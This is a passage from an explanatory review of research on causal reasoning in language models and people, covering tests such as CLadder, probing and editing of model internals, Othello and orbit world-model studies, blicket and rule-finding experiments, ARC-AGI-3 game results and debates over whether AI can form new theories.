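Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the attention heads in Gemma 4 12B, the components that carry information from one word to another. As in the experiments on the chess network, they copied internal values between runs, here a single head's activity from a run with one word of the question changed. Changing "north" to "south" alters the right answer, while changing "painting" to "mountain" doesn't. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if it affected the answer more with the first change, and content-sensitive if it affected the answer more with the second.

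The model had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's resemblance to people quickly faded. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar when they combined data from the 15 models that best matched people. They concluded that these models answer like people because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching too.

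The conclusion about the models is stronger than the one about people, because nobody examined the people's brains and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. But the result for the models has another possible explanation. Content-sensitive heads tend to come earlier in the network, and later heads use the output of earlier ones. Switching off the heads that respond to "soup" and "table" could therefore also disable any later causal reasoning about soup and tables. Consistent with this, switching them off reduced the models' accuracy as well as their resemblance to people.

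### Competence and performance

People may have good causal models and apply them badly. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is how they use that knowledge on a particular occasion. In earlier work, Lupyan found that people who know the rule for even numbers and can state it still sometimes call 798 odd, and that many of those who correctly call it even say it is less even than 400.

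Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their participants can represent causes abstractly, since someone who gives a wrong answer can see the mistake on reflection. But they argue that errors this consistent and predictable can't be dismissed as performance lapses. They also think pattern matching suits everyday life, where outcomes depend on many details that an abstract model would leave out.

Consistent errors don't show that people have a bad causal model, because people can misread a question in the same way twice. In conversation, people rarely mention a stove unless it matters. A participant who reads about a stew and a stove may picture the pot on the stove and correctly predict from her causal model that the stew will get warmer. Coffee is less misleading because people usually imagine it in a cup. If participants were first asked where the stew was, their answers would help to distinguish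 a bad causal model from a good one applied to the wrong scene.

More time to think should help someone who has the knowledge but fails to apply it. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, wrote more on the questions that people found harder. We would expect its high score if reasoning at length corrects first impressions, but Studdiford and Lupyan did not test the same model with its reasoning turned off.

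### Replacing familiar words

Tests that replace familiar words are meant to keep a model from using what it learned about the subject in training. Many of them use CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Each question describes a small causal system, gives some probabilities, and asks about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. GPT-4 originally scored 62%, and Meta's LLaMA, from February 2023, scored 44%.

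In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced variable names with labels such as X₁ and X₂ and kept the numbers the same. One of their examples shows how a familiar word can influence an answer. Among patients not assigned a drug, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among patients assigned the drug, the figures are 76% and 8%. The question is whether having a sister raises the chance of low cholesterol.

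We can answer this if we assume that the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister, and that nothing else influences both the assignment and cholesterol. The assignment lowers the share of people with a sister by 40 points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5, so having a sister changes the chance of low cholesterol by

(0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125

and the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B, from 2024, said no with 99% confidence. When Yu and Zhou replaced "having" and "cholesterol" with labels, it said yes with 55% confidence. It had probably relied on the fact that sisters don't affect cholesterol, which gives the right answer without the calculation.

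Across five small models from 2024, accuracy on interventional questions fell by an average of 7.6 points, about two-thirds of the models' advantage over guessing. Nine larger models from 2024 and 2025 lost 6.7 points on average. Of the nine, Hermes 3 improved slightly, and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, at 10.2 points. All of these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which could reason first, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

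Newer models that reason before answering seem to do much better. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on every version of CLadder, including one with nonsense words.

| Models | Reasoning before the answer | Familiar words | Labels or nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models (2024) | No | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Nine larger models (2024–2025) | No | 64.2% | 57.5% |
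| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Yes | 94.7% | 94.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-5.5 row covers all kinds of question and the other two cover only interventional ones. But the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar words has almost disappeared. GPT-5.5 also scored 95.2% on questions whose stated facts contradict common sense. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, which came later.

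Some of the earlier drop may also have come from the test itself. In one of Yu and Zhou's examples, the program replaced "drinking" in the question but not "drink" in the data, so the question was about something that wasn't in the data. They also report much larger drops, of about 30 and 18 points for the nine larger models, on two tests of everyday causal knowledge where the program replaced every noun. Nobody can say whether an X₁ breaks when it falls onto an X₂, so these drops are weak evidence about causal reasoning.

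### Shortcuts in the questions

A high score with nonsense words is good evidence of causal reasoning only if the questions have no other giveaways, and Clarke and colleagues found several in CLadder. A program generates the questions from templates, and a model can answer many of those about a treatment's effect by comparing the first two probabilities. This shortcut involves no causal reasoning, and it would fail on the ward where the treatment had become dangerous in severe cases. If the question began with the recovery rates for mild cases, 80% without treatment and 90% with it, the shortcut would favor treating everyone, which would lower overall recovery. CLadder rarely includes such conflicts, so the shortcut nearly always works there.

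Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features of CLadder questions such as the first two probabilities, the question's length and whether it contains the word "increase". The classifier then answered 87% of a separate set of CLadder questions correctly. Developers may have trained newer language models on CLadder too, since many copies are online. Those models could then have learned its templates without seeing the particular test questions.

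Five of the newer models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers removed the background and the description of what causes what from the questions. They stayed 11 to 21 points above chance even without some or all of the probabilities. But tiny changes sometimes had large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

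This evidence is damaging for CLadder, but it doesn't show that the best models only use shortcuts. A model can often guess a missing causal diagram from the variables and probabilities in the question, as a statistician might. The random forest also failed on one type of question, about what would have happened in a single case governed by fixed rules. It scored 49%, while GPT-5.5 scored 94% and GPT-5.6 Sol, from later in 2026, scored 93%. The shortcuts the random forest found can't explain the language models' scores, although subtler ones might.

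The most puzzling result comes from CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. Every commercial model scored about 50%, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%, and four open models that the researchers trained further on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%. It is strange that commercial models developed three years apart did equally badly, so somebody should check the instructions and the answer key before concluding that these models' success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar questions.

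Training can produce some causal reasoning ability that carries over to new questions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as computer programs whose variables have meaningless names. Running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, so these programs can supply unlimited training examples. Models trained on these examples improved on medical questions they hadn't seen and on tests that other researchers had built. They can't have improved by remembering facts about the variables, because the names had no meaning.

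### Long chains of consequences

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show the steps a model took to reach it. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, instead collected 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. These questions have no single right answer, so they judged whether each response stuck to the premise and explained how one event led to the next.

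Wang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, break each response into claims and causal links. Half the score is the share of links that the response clearly supports. The other half is based on a checklist of what a good answer to that question should cover. They tested six models from late 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 52.0.

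The most common fault in responses that scored below 60 was stating a consequence without explaining how it came about. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak responses and between 60% and 70% of the other models'. Between 30% and 39% of the other models' weak responses drifted from the premise, for instance by reverting to real-world conditions, compared with 14.5% of GPT-5.5's. All six models supported their causal links better in science and engineering than in history and society, where fewer stable laws constrain what happens next.

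The automatic scores correlated fairly well with human judgments (0.83, compared with 0.94 between judges). But the scores measure whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true, so a model could score well with a detailed, coherent story about events that would never have happened. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask people to answer the questions, and people writing about a world without smartphones would probably leave gaps too.

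### A correct signal behind a wrong answer

Language models can also contain information that they don't express. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 80 yes-or-no questions from CLadder. The evidence stated in these questions contradicts common knowledge, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Each model answered between 35% and 53% of the questions correctly.

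Ding and Zhang also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values. They trained it only on questions where the evidence agrees with common knowledge, then tested it on the 80 where the evidence contradicts it. For every model, the probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least about 97% of the time. The form of the question also made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked plainly whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between two arrows showing the direction of the effect.

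A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Ding and Zhang erased the part of the model's internal values that the probe relied on. This shrank the difference between the model's responses to a question and to its reversed version by 96%, while erasing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model had therefore been using this information to tell the questions apart. But adjusting only that part did not reliably change the model's answers. When they copied in the whole internal state from a similar question that agreed with common sense, 57% of 42 wrong answers became correct, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

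The 97% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe may partly have learned to recognise the question's format, and a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67% on others. Their results still give the distinction between competence and performance a concrete meaning in a machine, because a network can contain the right answer but give a wrong one. It can also reach a correct answer through a shortcut.

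### Evidence of having and using a causal model

Researchers therefore have to combine several methods, because each of them reveals something different.

| Method | Whether the system has a causal model | Whether it uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Correct answers to new questions count in favour, unless a shortcut would give the same answers | Answers alone don't reveal how the system reached them |
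| Reading internal values with a probe | The information is present, or something closely correlated with it is | Unknown |
| Editing internal values | Counts in favour if the answers change as a causal model would predict | The answers depend on the values that the researchers edited |
| Training the system on a related task | Quick learning suggests that it already had the relevant structure | Failure shows that it doesn't readily apply such a structure to the new task |

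Editing a network's internal representations gives the most direct evidence that the network uses them, as it did for look-ahead in chess networks. Editing works best when researchers know exactly what the network should represent, so games are a good place to start.

### A game board that researchers can edit

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues described a small transformer they had trained on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board, and the network learned to predict which moves could come next. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

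A network could in principle do this by memorising sequences. To rule out the simplest form of memorisation, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in the excluded games. They then trained probes on the original network's internal values, and the probes classified each square as empty, black or white with less than 2% error.

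Next, the researchers edited the network's internal values to change the colour of one disc on this internal board, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions changed to match the new board. On average it made about 0.1 mistakes per position, compared with about 2.7 when they scored its unedited predictions against the new board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, which the network couldn't have memorised. The network therefore has a representation of the board and uses it to make its predictions.

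This representation may still consist of many small patterns. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others reported evidence that the network computes the board from many local rules, each covering a few squares in particular circumstances. If so, the network's world model is made of patterns, and pattern matching and world models are not competing explanations in this case. Building such a model is easier for Othello than for a hospital ward, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while the ward's records leave out how ill each patient was.

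### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Accurate prediction doesn't always produce such a representation. Astronomers could predict where the planets would be from Kepler's ellipses before Newton explained the orbits by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also says what would happen if somebody changed a mass or a distance, and it applies to comets and tides as well as planets. Kepler's ellipses describe only the orbits.

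Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested which of these a network learns when it is good at predicting orbits. They trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have learned this quickly, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best fit its predictions was complicated and made no physical sense. Different samples of solar systems also gave different formulas, so the network was not using a single law, even an incorrect one.

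They applied the same method to Othello, training networks a little further to output the whole board. The networks often output a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the right one. This suggests that the networks had learned mainly the distinctions that matter for predicting moves, since nothing in their training rewarded telling such boards apart.

The network in the orbit study may still have stored information about forces in a form that a little extra training couldn't convert into Newton's terms, and the researchers did not edit its internal values to find out what its predictions depended on. But its accuracy on ordinary orbits did not guarantee that it could predict what would happen if a planet suddenly doubled in mass. It also had to learn from the orbits it was given and could not move a planet and watch what happened, as a learner can in tests that allow intervention.

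## Experiments in which the learner must act to find the rules

Psychologists have used one such test, the blicket detector, since Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. The detector is a box that lights up or plays music when somebody puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the box needs just one blicket to turn on (an "any" rule) or all of them at once (an "all" rule).

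Adults tend to miss "all" rules, even when they see evidence from which preschool children readily infer them. But in the experiments that showed this, the adults only watched tests that somebody else had chosen. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether adults do better when they choose the tests themselves.

### Why "any" is easier to establish than "all"

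Their version has four objects and a machine that responds to "nexioms", a new name meant to keep participants from relying on what they knew about blickets. A full explanation of the machine is a set of nexioms and a rule. Four objects form 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, so with two rules there are 32 possible explanations. A test that reduces the number of possible explanations from N₁ to N₂ gives log₂(N₁/N₂) bits of information.

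Suppose that objects A and B are the nexioms, and that a learner starts by putting A on the machine alone. If the rule is "any", the machine turns on. Only 9 explanations fit this result: the eight sets that contain A under the "any" rule, and A by itself under the "all" rule. The test provides 1.8 bits. If the rule is "all", the machine stays off, 23 explanations remain and the test provides only 0.5 bits. (This counts a machine with no nexioms as one that never turns on.)

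The gap grows if she then tries each object alone. Under the "any" rule, A and B turn the machine on, C and D don't, and only the correct explanation is left. Under the "all" rule, none of them turns it on, and 13 explanations are left.

A different set of tests would reverse this. Suppose she puts three objects on the machine at a time, leaving out a different one in each test. Under the "all" rule, the machine stays off when A or B is missing and turns on when C or D is missing, which again leaves one explanation. Under the "any" rule, it turns on every time and 11 explanations remain. The "all" rule is therefore harder mainly for people who start with single objects. The average participant started that way and moved gradually to pairs, while the most successful participants quickly turned to combinations.

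### Exploring, watching and proposing

Samiei and colleagues divided 306 adults into three equal groups. The explorers tested whatever they liked and stopped when they wanted. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and their results. Each proposer chose tests but received the results of a matched explorer's tests instead of her own. Half of each group had an "any" machine and half an "all" machine. Participants then named the nexioms and chose between the two rules, which the researchers described only at that point.

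On the "all" machine, the groups did as follows.

| Group | Named exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |
| Guessing | 6% | 50% |

Acting helped the explorers because a learner who chooses her own tests can check whatever she is unsure about at that moment. It didn't help by removing a confounder from the data, as tossing a coin did for the ward program, because the observers saw the same evidence and all of it came from interventions. With 51 people per group on each machine, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 69% to 45%, though it could more easily explain the gap in choosing the rule.

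Samiei and colleagues conclude from the proposers' low scores that people must see the results of the tests they plan, not just plan them. That is plausible, but a proposer may have mistaken a result for the answer to her own test, in which case her mistakes could come from wrong evidence as much as from a lack of control.

Explorers still had more trouble with the "all" rule than with the "any" rule. On the "all" machine, 34 of 51 found both the objects and the rule, compared with 48 of 51 on the "any" machine. Those 34 ran 11.2 tests on average and the whole group ran 9.6, so those who failed stopped after about six on average.

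### Language models at the same machine

The researchers gave the task to six language models, which played 24 games under each rule.

| Learner | Fully correct, "any" rule | Fully correct, "all" rule | Average tests in correct "all" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
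| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5, from August 2025, did better than the average adult under the "all" rule (92% against 67%) and used slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remained below the top human performers, six people they selected for getting everything right. No model could therefore have beaten these people on accuracy. The six also averaged 8.5 tests, fewer than GPT-5.

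The other models had the same weakness as adults, often in a more extreme form. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had already found this in 2025. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the models reliably inferred "any" rules but failed on "all" rules. This resembles the bias of adults more than the open-minded exploration of young children.

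Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two aids: a plan that divided the investigation into stages, and monitors that checked for signs that the current set of hypotheses was too narrow. One monitor used a second, smaller model to score from 0 to 10 how far an earlier rule seemed to have stopped working. At 6 or above, it added a new stage to the plan, with instructions to look for a changed rule. The staged plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy after the change, while the monitors mainly kept the model from settling on the old rule too early. However, the system was recognising a possibility that its designers had already written into the monitor. The aids gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the detector worked only some of the time.

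### Looking for evidence against one's own guess

A learner who chooses her own tests can choose them badly. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 hears "yes" and keeps her wrong guess, whereas a "yes" to 1, 2, 3 would have refuted it.

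*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) notes that only six of Wason's participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had proposed about 1.8 triples that contradicted their current guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others. Psychologists call the preference for tests that fit one's guess confirmation bias. This preference isn't always a fault, because a triple that fits the guess can refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. For example, someone who suspects "increasing numbers" might try 1, 2, 3 and hear "no".

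Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven language models, counting a model with its reasoning turned on and off as two. All of them favoured tests that fitted their guesses, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. The researchers then tried two instructions that help people. The first was to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the five that didn't, the first instruction raised the average from about 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

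Reasoning at length didn't remove the bias. With its reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the puzzles instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So models can get better at finding rules without getting better at looking for counterexamples, though they seem to do best when they do both. The habit of looking for counterexamples also carries over to other tasks. After training on its own transcripts from the "opposites" condition, the smaller Qwen3-8B did better on a blicket task without being told to think in opposites. It also corrected more of its own mistakes in mathematics, eventually solving 60% of one set of competition problems, up from 33% before the training.

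### Games without instructions

In blicket and number puzzles, the learner is told what to look for. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test without that guidance, made up of 135 small computer games. The player has to discover what the controls do, how the objects interact and even what counts as winning. Language models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win.

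The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. The designers left out numbers, letters and cultural symbols, and tried to avoid similarities to existing games. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

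The score depends on how many actions a system needs on its first encounter with a game. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

up to a small bonus for beating people, where a is the system's number of actions and h is the number that a typical successful person needed. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, and a run ends when the system has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level.

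The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. That figure describes people as a group, since ten people tried each game and the foundation kept only the games that at least two finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

In March 2026 the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

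### Correct effects and false theories

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays, including the models' reasoning, to find out why. The analysts used AI tools to compare the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was correctly identifying what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined these findings into a way to reproduce the picture, and it scored zero. In Pearl's terms, it correctly answered two questions about interventions but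 had no model that related the answers to the goal.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or about flooding a board with colour. It took a key-matching game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The model inferred the rules of the whole game from a resemblance on the screen, then wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in the familiar game. People may make a similar mistake when they picture the stew on the stove instead of on the table.

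Success on one level was poor evidence that a model understood the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake did not matter. The second level required the player to push shapes into matching outlines. Opus 4.7 kept a version of its theory, that clicking each target would fill it, and never recovered. Similarly, the theorems on adaptation tie a causal model to success across many changes, not to success in one setting.

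The two models failed in different ways. ARC Prize describes Opus 4.7 as quick to form a theory and act on it, even when the theory was false. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ka59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character the player could switch to, but made no plan that used them. These descriptions rest partly on what the models wrote about their own play, and GPT-5.5 wrote its comments in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself.

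### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly in the second half of the year. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

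| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Reasoning preserved |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated in the list |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Reasoning preserved |

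Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the special setup, although the list of results doesn't separate the two setups.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline was the median among only the people who completed the level. ARC Prize found that once a model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

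While working out a game, Astra invented a compact notation in its notes to record where objects were, which control did what and which steps to take next. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Opus 4.7 had failed to connect an effect to a plan in this way.

In a third setup, Astra could also write and run programs. In the game tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes. It then wrote others for combat and for guards on patrol, and one that compared predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra had thus built a simulator of the game from its own experience, which it could search before making a move. AlphaZero searches in a similar way, but people gave it the rules of its games.

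### What the setup contributes

The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software that connected it to the game. OpenAI had pointed out this effect in July. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes, and deleted the oldest part of the record once a game grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

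ARC Prize replied that one standard setup, without features specific to any company, allows fair comparisons, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Nobody asks human testers to forget their reasoning after each move, so the standard setup understates what these models can do in ordinary use. But it does show whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. The two scores describe different systems, a model with its own notes and a model with a fuller memory. As Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries implies, whether "the agent" adapts well to new games depends on whether we count its memory as part of it.

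A fuller memory matters more than thinking longer before each move. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score on the standard setup. This result is consistent with Yamin and colleagues' proof that an agent facing situations that look alike needs to remember what distinguishes them.

### What brute-force exploration can achieve

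A system can make progress in these games without any theory. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program entered in a preview competition with six games and 52 levels. The program learns nothing from one level to the next. It records every screen it has seen and what each action did there, then heads for the nearest screen with an action it hasn't tried. It tries conspicuous objects first, since they are more likely to be buttons.

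The program solved a median of 30 levels in full-length runs of up to 96,000 actions per game. With 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels in the three games the organisers had kept private. In those three games, an entry based on GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels, and choosing actions at random solved 6.

The program's record is a model of interventions because it lists what each action did on each screen. But it works like a lookup table, so it can't be used to predict what an action will do on a screen the program hasn't seen. Opus 4.7 formed general theories about screens it hadn't seen, but they were often wrong. In a small game, a reliable record can be more useful than a false theory. In larger games, the program ran out of time because there were too many screens to visit.

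Exhaustive trial and error scores close to zero under the final scoring system. A program that needs 4,000 actions where a person needs 50 would get less than 0.02% for the level, and the five-fold limit would stop it long before then. This approach therefore can't explain how Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Practice on similar games is a more plausible alternative. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, used their correct colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on a separate private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated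 the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created the separate set, thinks this is consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, answers that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

If training did help, the models may have learned general habits of investigation, as Qwen3-8B did from number puzzles, or they may have learned many likely game rules. Either would let them find the rules of a new game in fewer actions, but only the habits would help much with a rule unlike any they had learned. Researchers could test this by comparing the models on games with ordinary rules and on games with strange rules that people find just as hard.

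### Fixed rules and a clear goal

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models, accepts that Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that a near-perfect score doesn't amount to general intelligence.

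Determinism makes causal learning much easier. If the same action on the same screen always has the same effect, one try reveals that effect, and the undo key lets the player go back and try something else. The player also chooses every move itself, so no doctor's habits can confound the results. The ward program, by contrast, needs many patients to rank even two options, and nobody can undo a treatment.

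## What AI systems have done on real problems

Outside games, people often have to take actions they can't undo. Some researchers doubt that AI systems can do original work in these situations, because the systems learn from records of what people have already written and done. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI bases its predictions on past data, while people form causal theories that go beyond the existing data and then experiment to get the data they lack.

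### Birds, gliders and a language model from 1633

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and that the heaviest ones struggle to take off. He concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin agreed, and would-be aviators kept crashing. Anyone who matched their beliefs to the evidence would have agreed with LeConte. Wilbur and Orville Wright instead studied how birds fly, divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes.

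LeConte described birds accurately, but his pattern couldn't tell anyone what would happen if they built a larger wing or moved it faster. The formula that the Wrights used could:

lift = k × area × speed² × C

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. With k at 0.0033 and C at 0.5, a wing of 510 square feet moving at 30 miles an hour lifts about 757 pounds, roughly the weight of their 1903 aeroplane with a pilot. At 15 miles an hour it lifts only 189 pounds. Earlier experimenters had set k at 0.005, which overestimates lift by half. The Wrights discovered the error because their gliders lifted less than the formula predicted.

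Felin and Holweg then imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. Nearly all of those texts put the earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would contradict Galileo's view. They would also be more likely to support the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, because the model's only measure of a claim would be how often writers had made it.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also held on to unpopular beliefs, and theirs were false. The Wrights' belief explains why they kept going, but they learned which wings worked by testing them in a wind tunnel and on gliders. *Theory-Based Decisions* cites randomised trials that it says strongly support teaching entrepreneurs to form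 and test their own theories. Those trials are evidence that the method helps people, but not that a machine couldn't use it.

### Replies to Felin and Holweg

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate about business strategy, includes several replies. Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights drew on 30 years of earlier research, and argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Felipe Csaszar adds that people also learn only from past experience. He thinks a machine can make up for rough judgement by searching on an enormous scale, as chess programs do. Felin answers that most of the astronomically many possible combinations are useless, so recombination alone can't explain why anyone tries the right one.

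Felin also says that researchers have now built something like the model from 1633. A team at the University of Zurich trained language models called Ranke-4B only on texts from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. In his view, these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and produce nothing useful about the future. But the models are small (the name refers to 4 billion parameters), and they learn only from text, whereas Galileo also had a telescope. A better test would be to give a large model of this kind some instruments and a problem that scientists solved soon after its cutoff.

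Hunter (2024), in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"*, shows that a model can at least voice an unpopular belief. Claude 3 Sonnet denied that a table is conscious, but when he asked it to answer as a creative scientist, it speculated that the table might be. This is a weak reply, because strange claims are easier to produce than to test. His better argument is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and a system that learns to predict the next word could also learn to choose the next action. He agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that can't act on its environment can't produce new knowledge about it.

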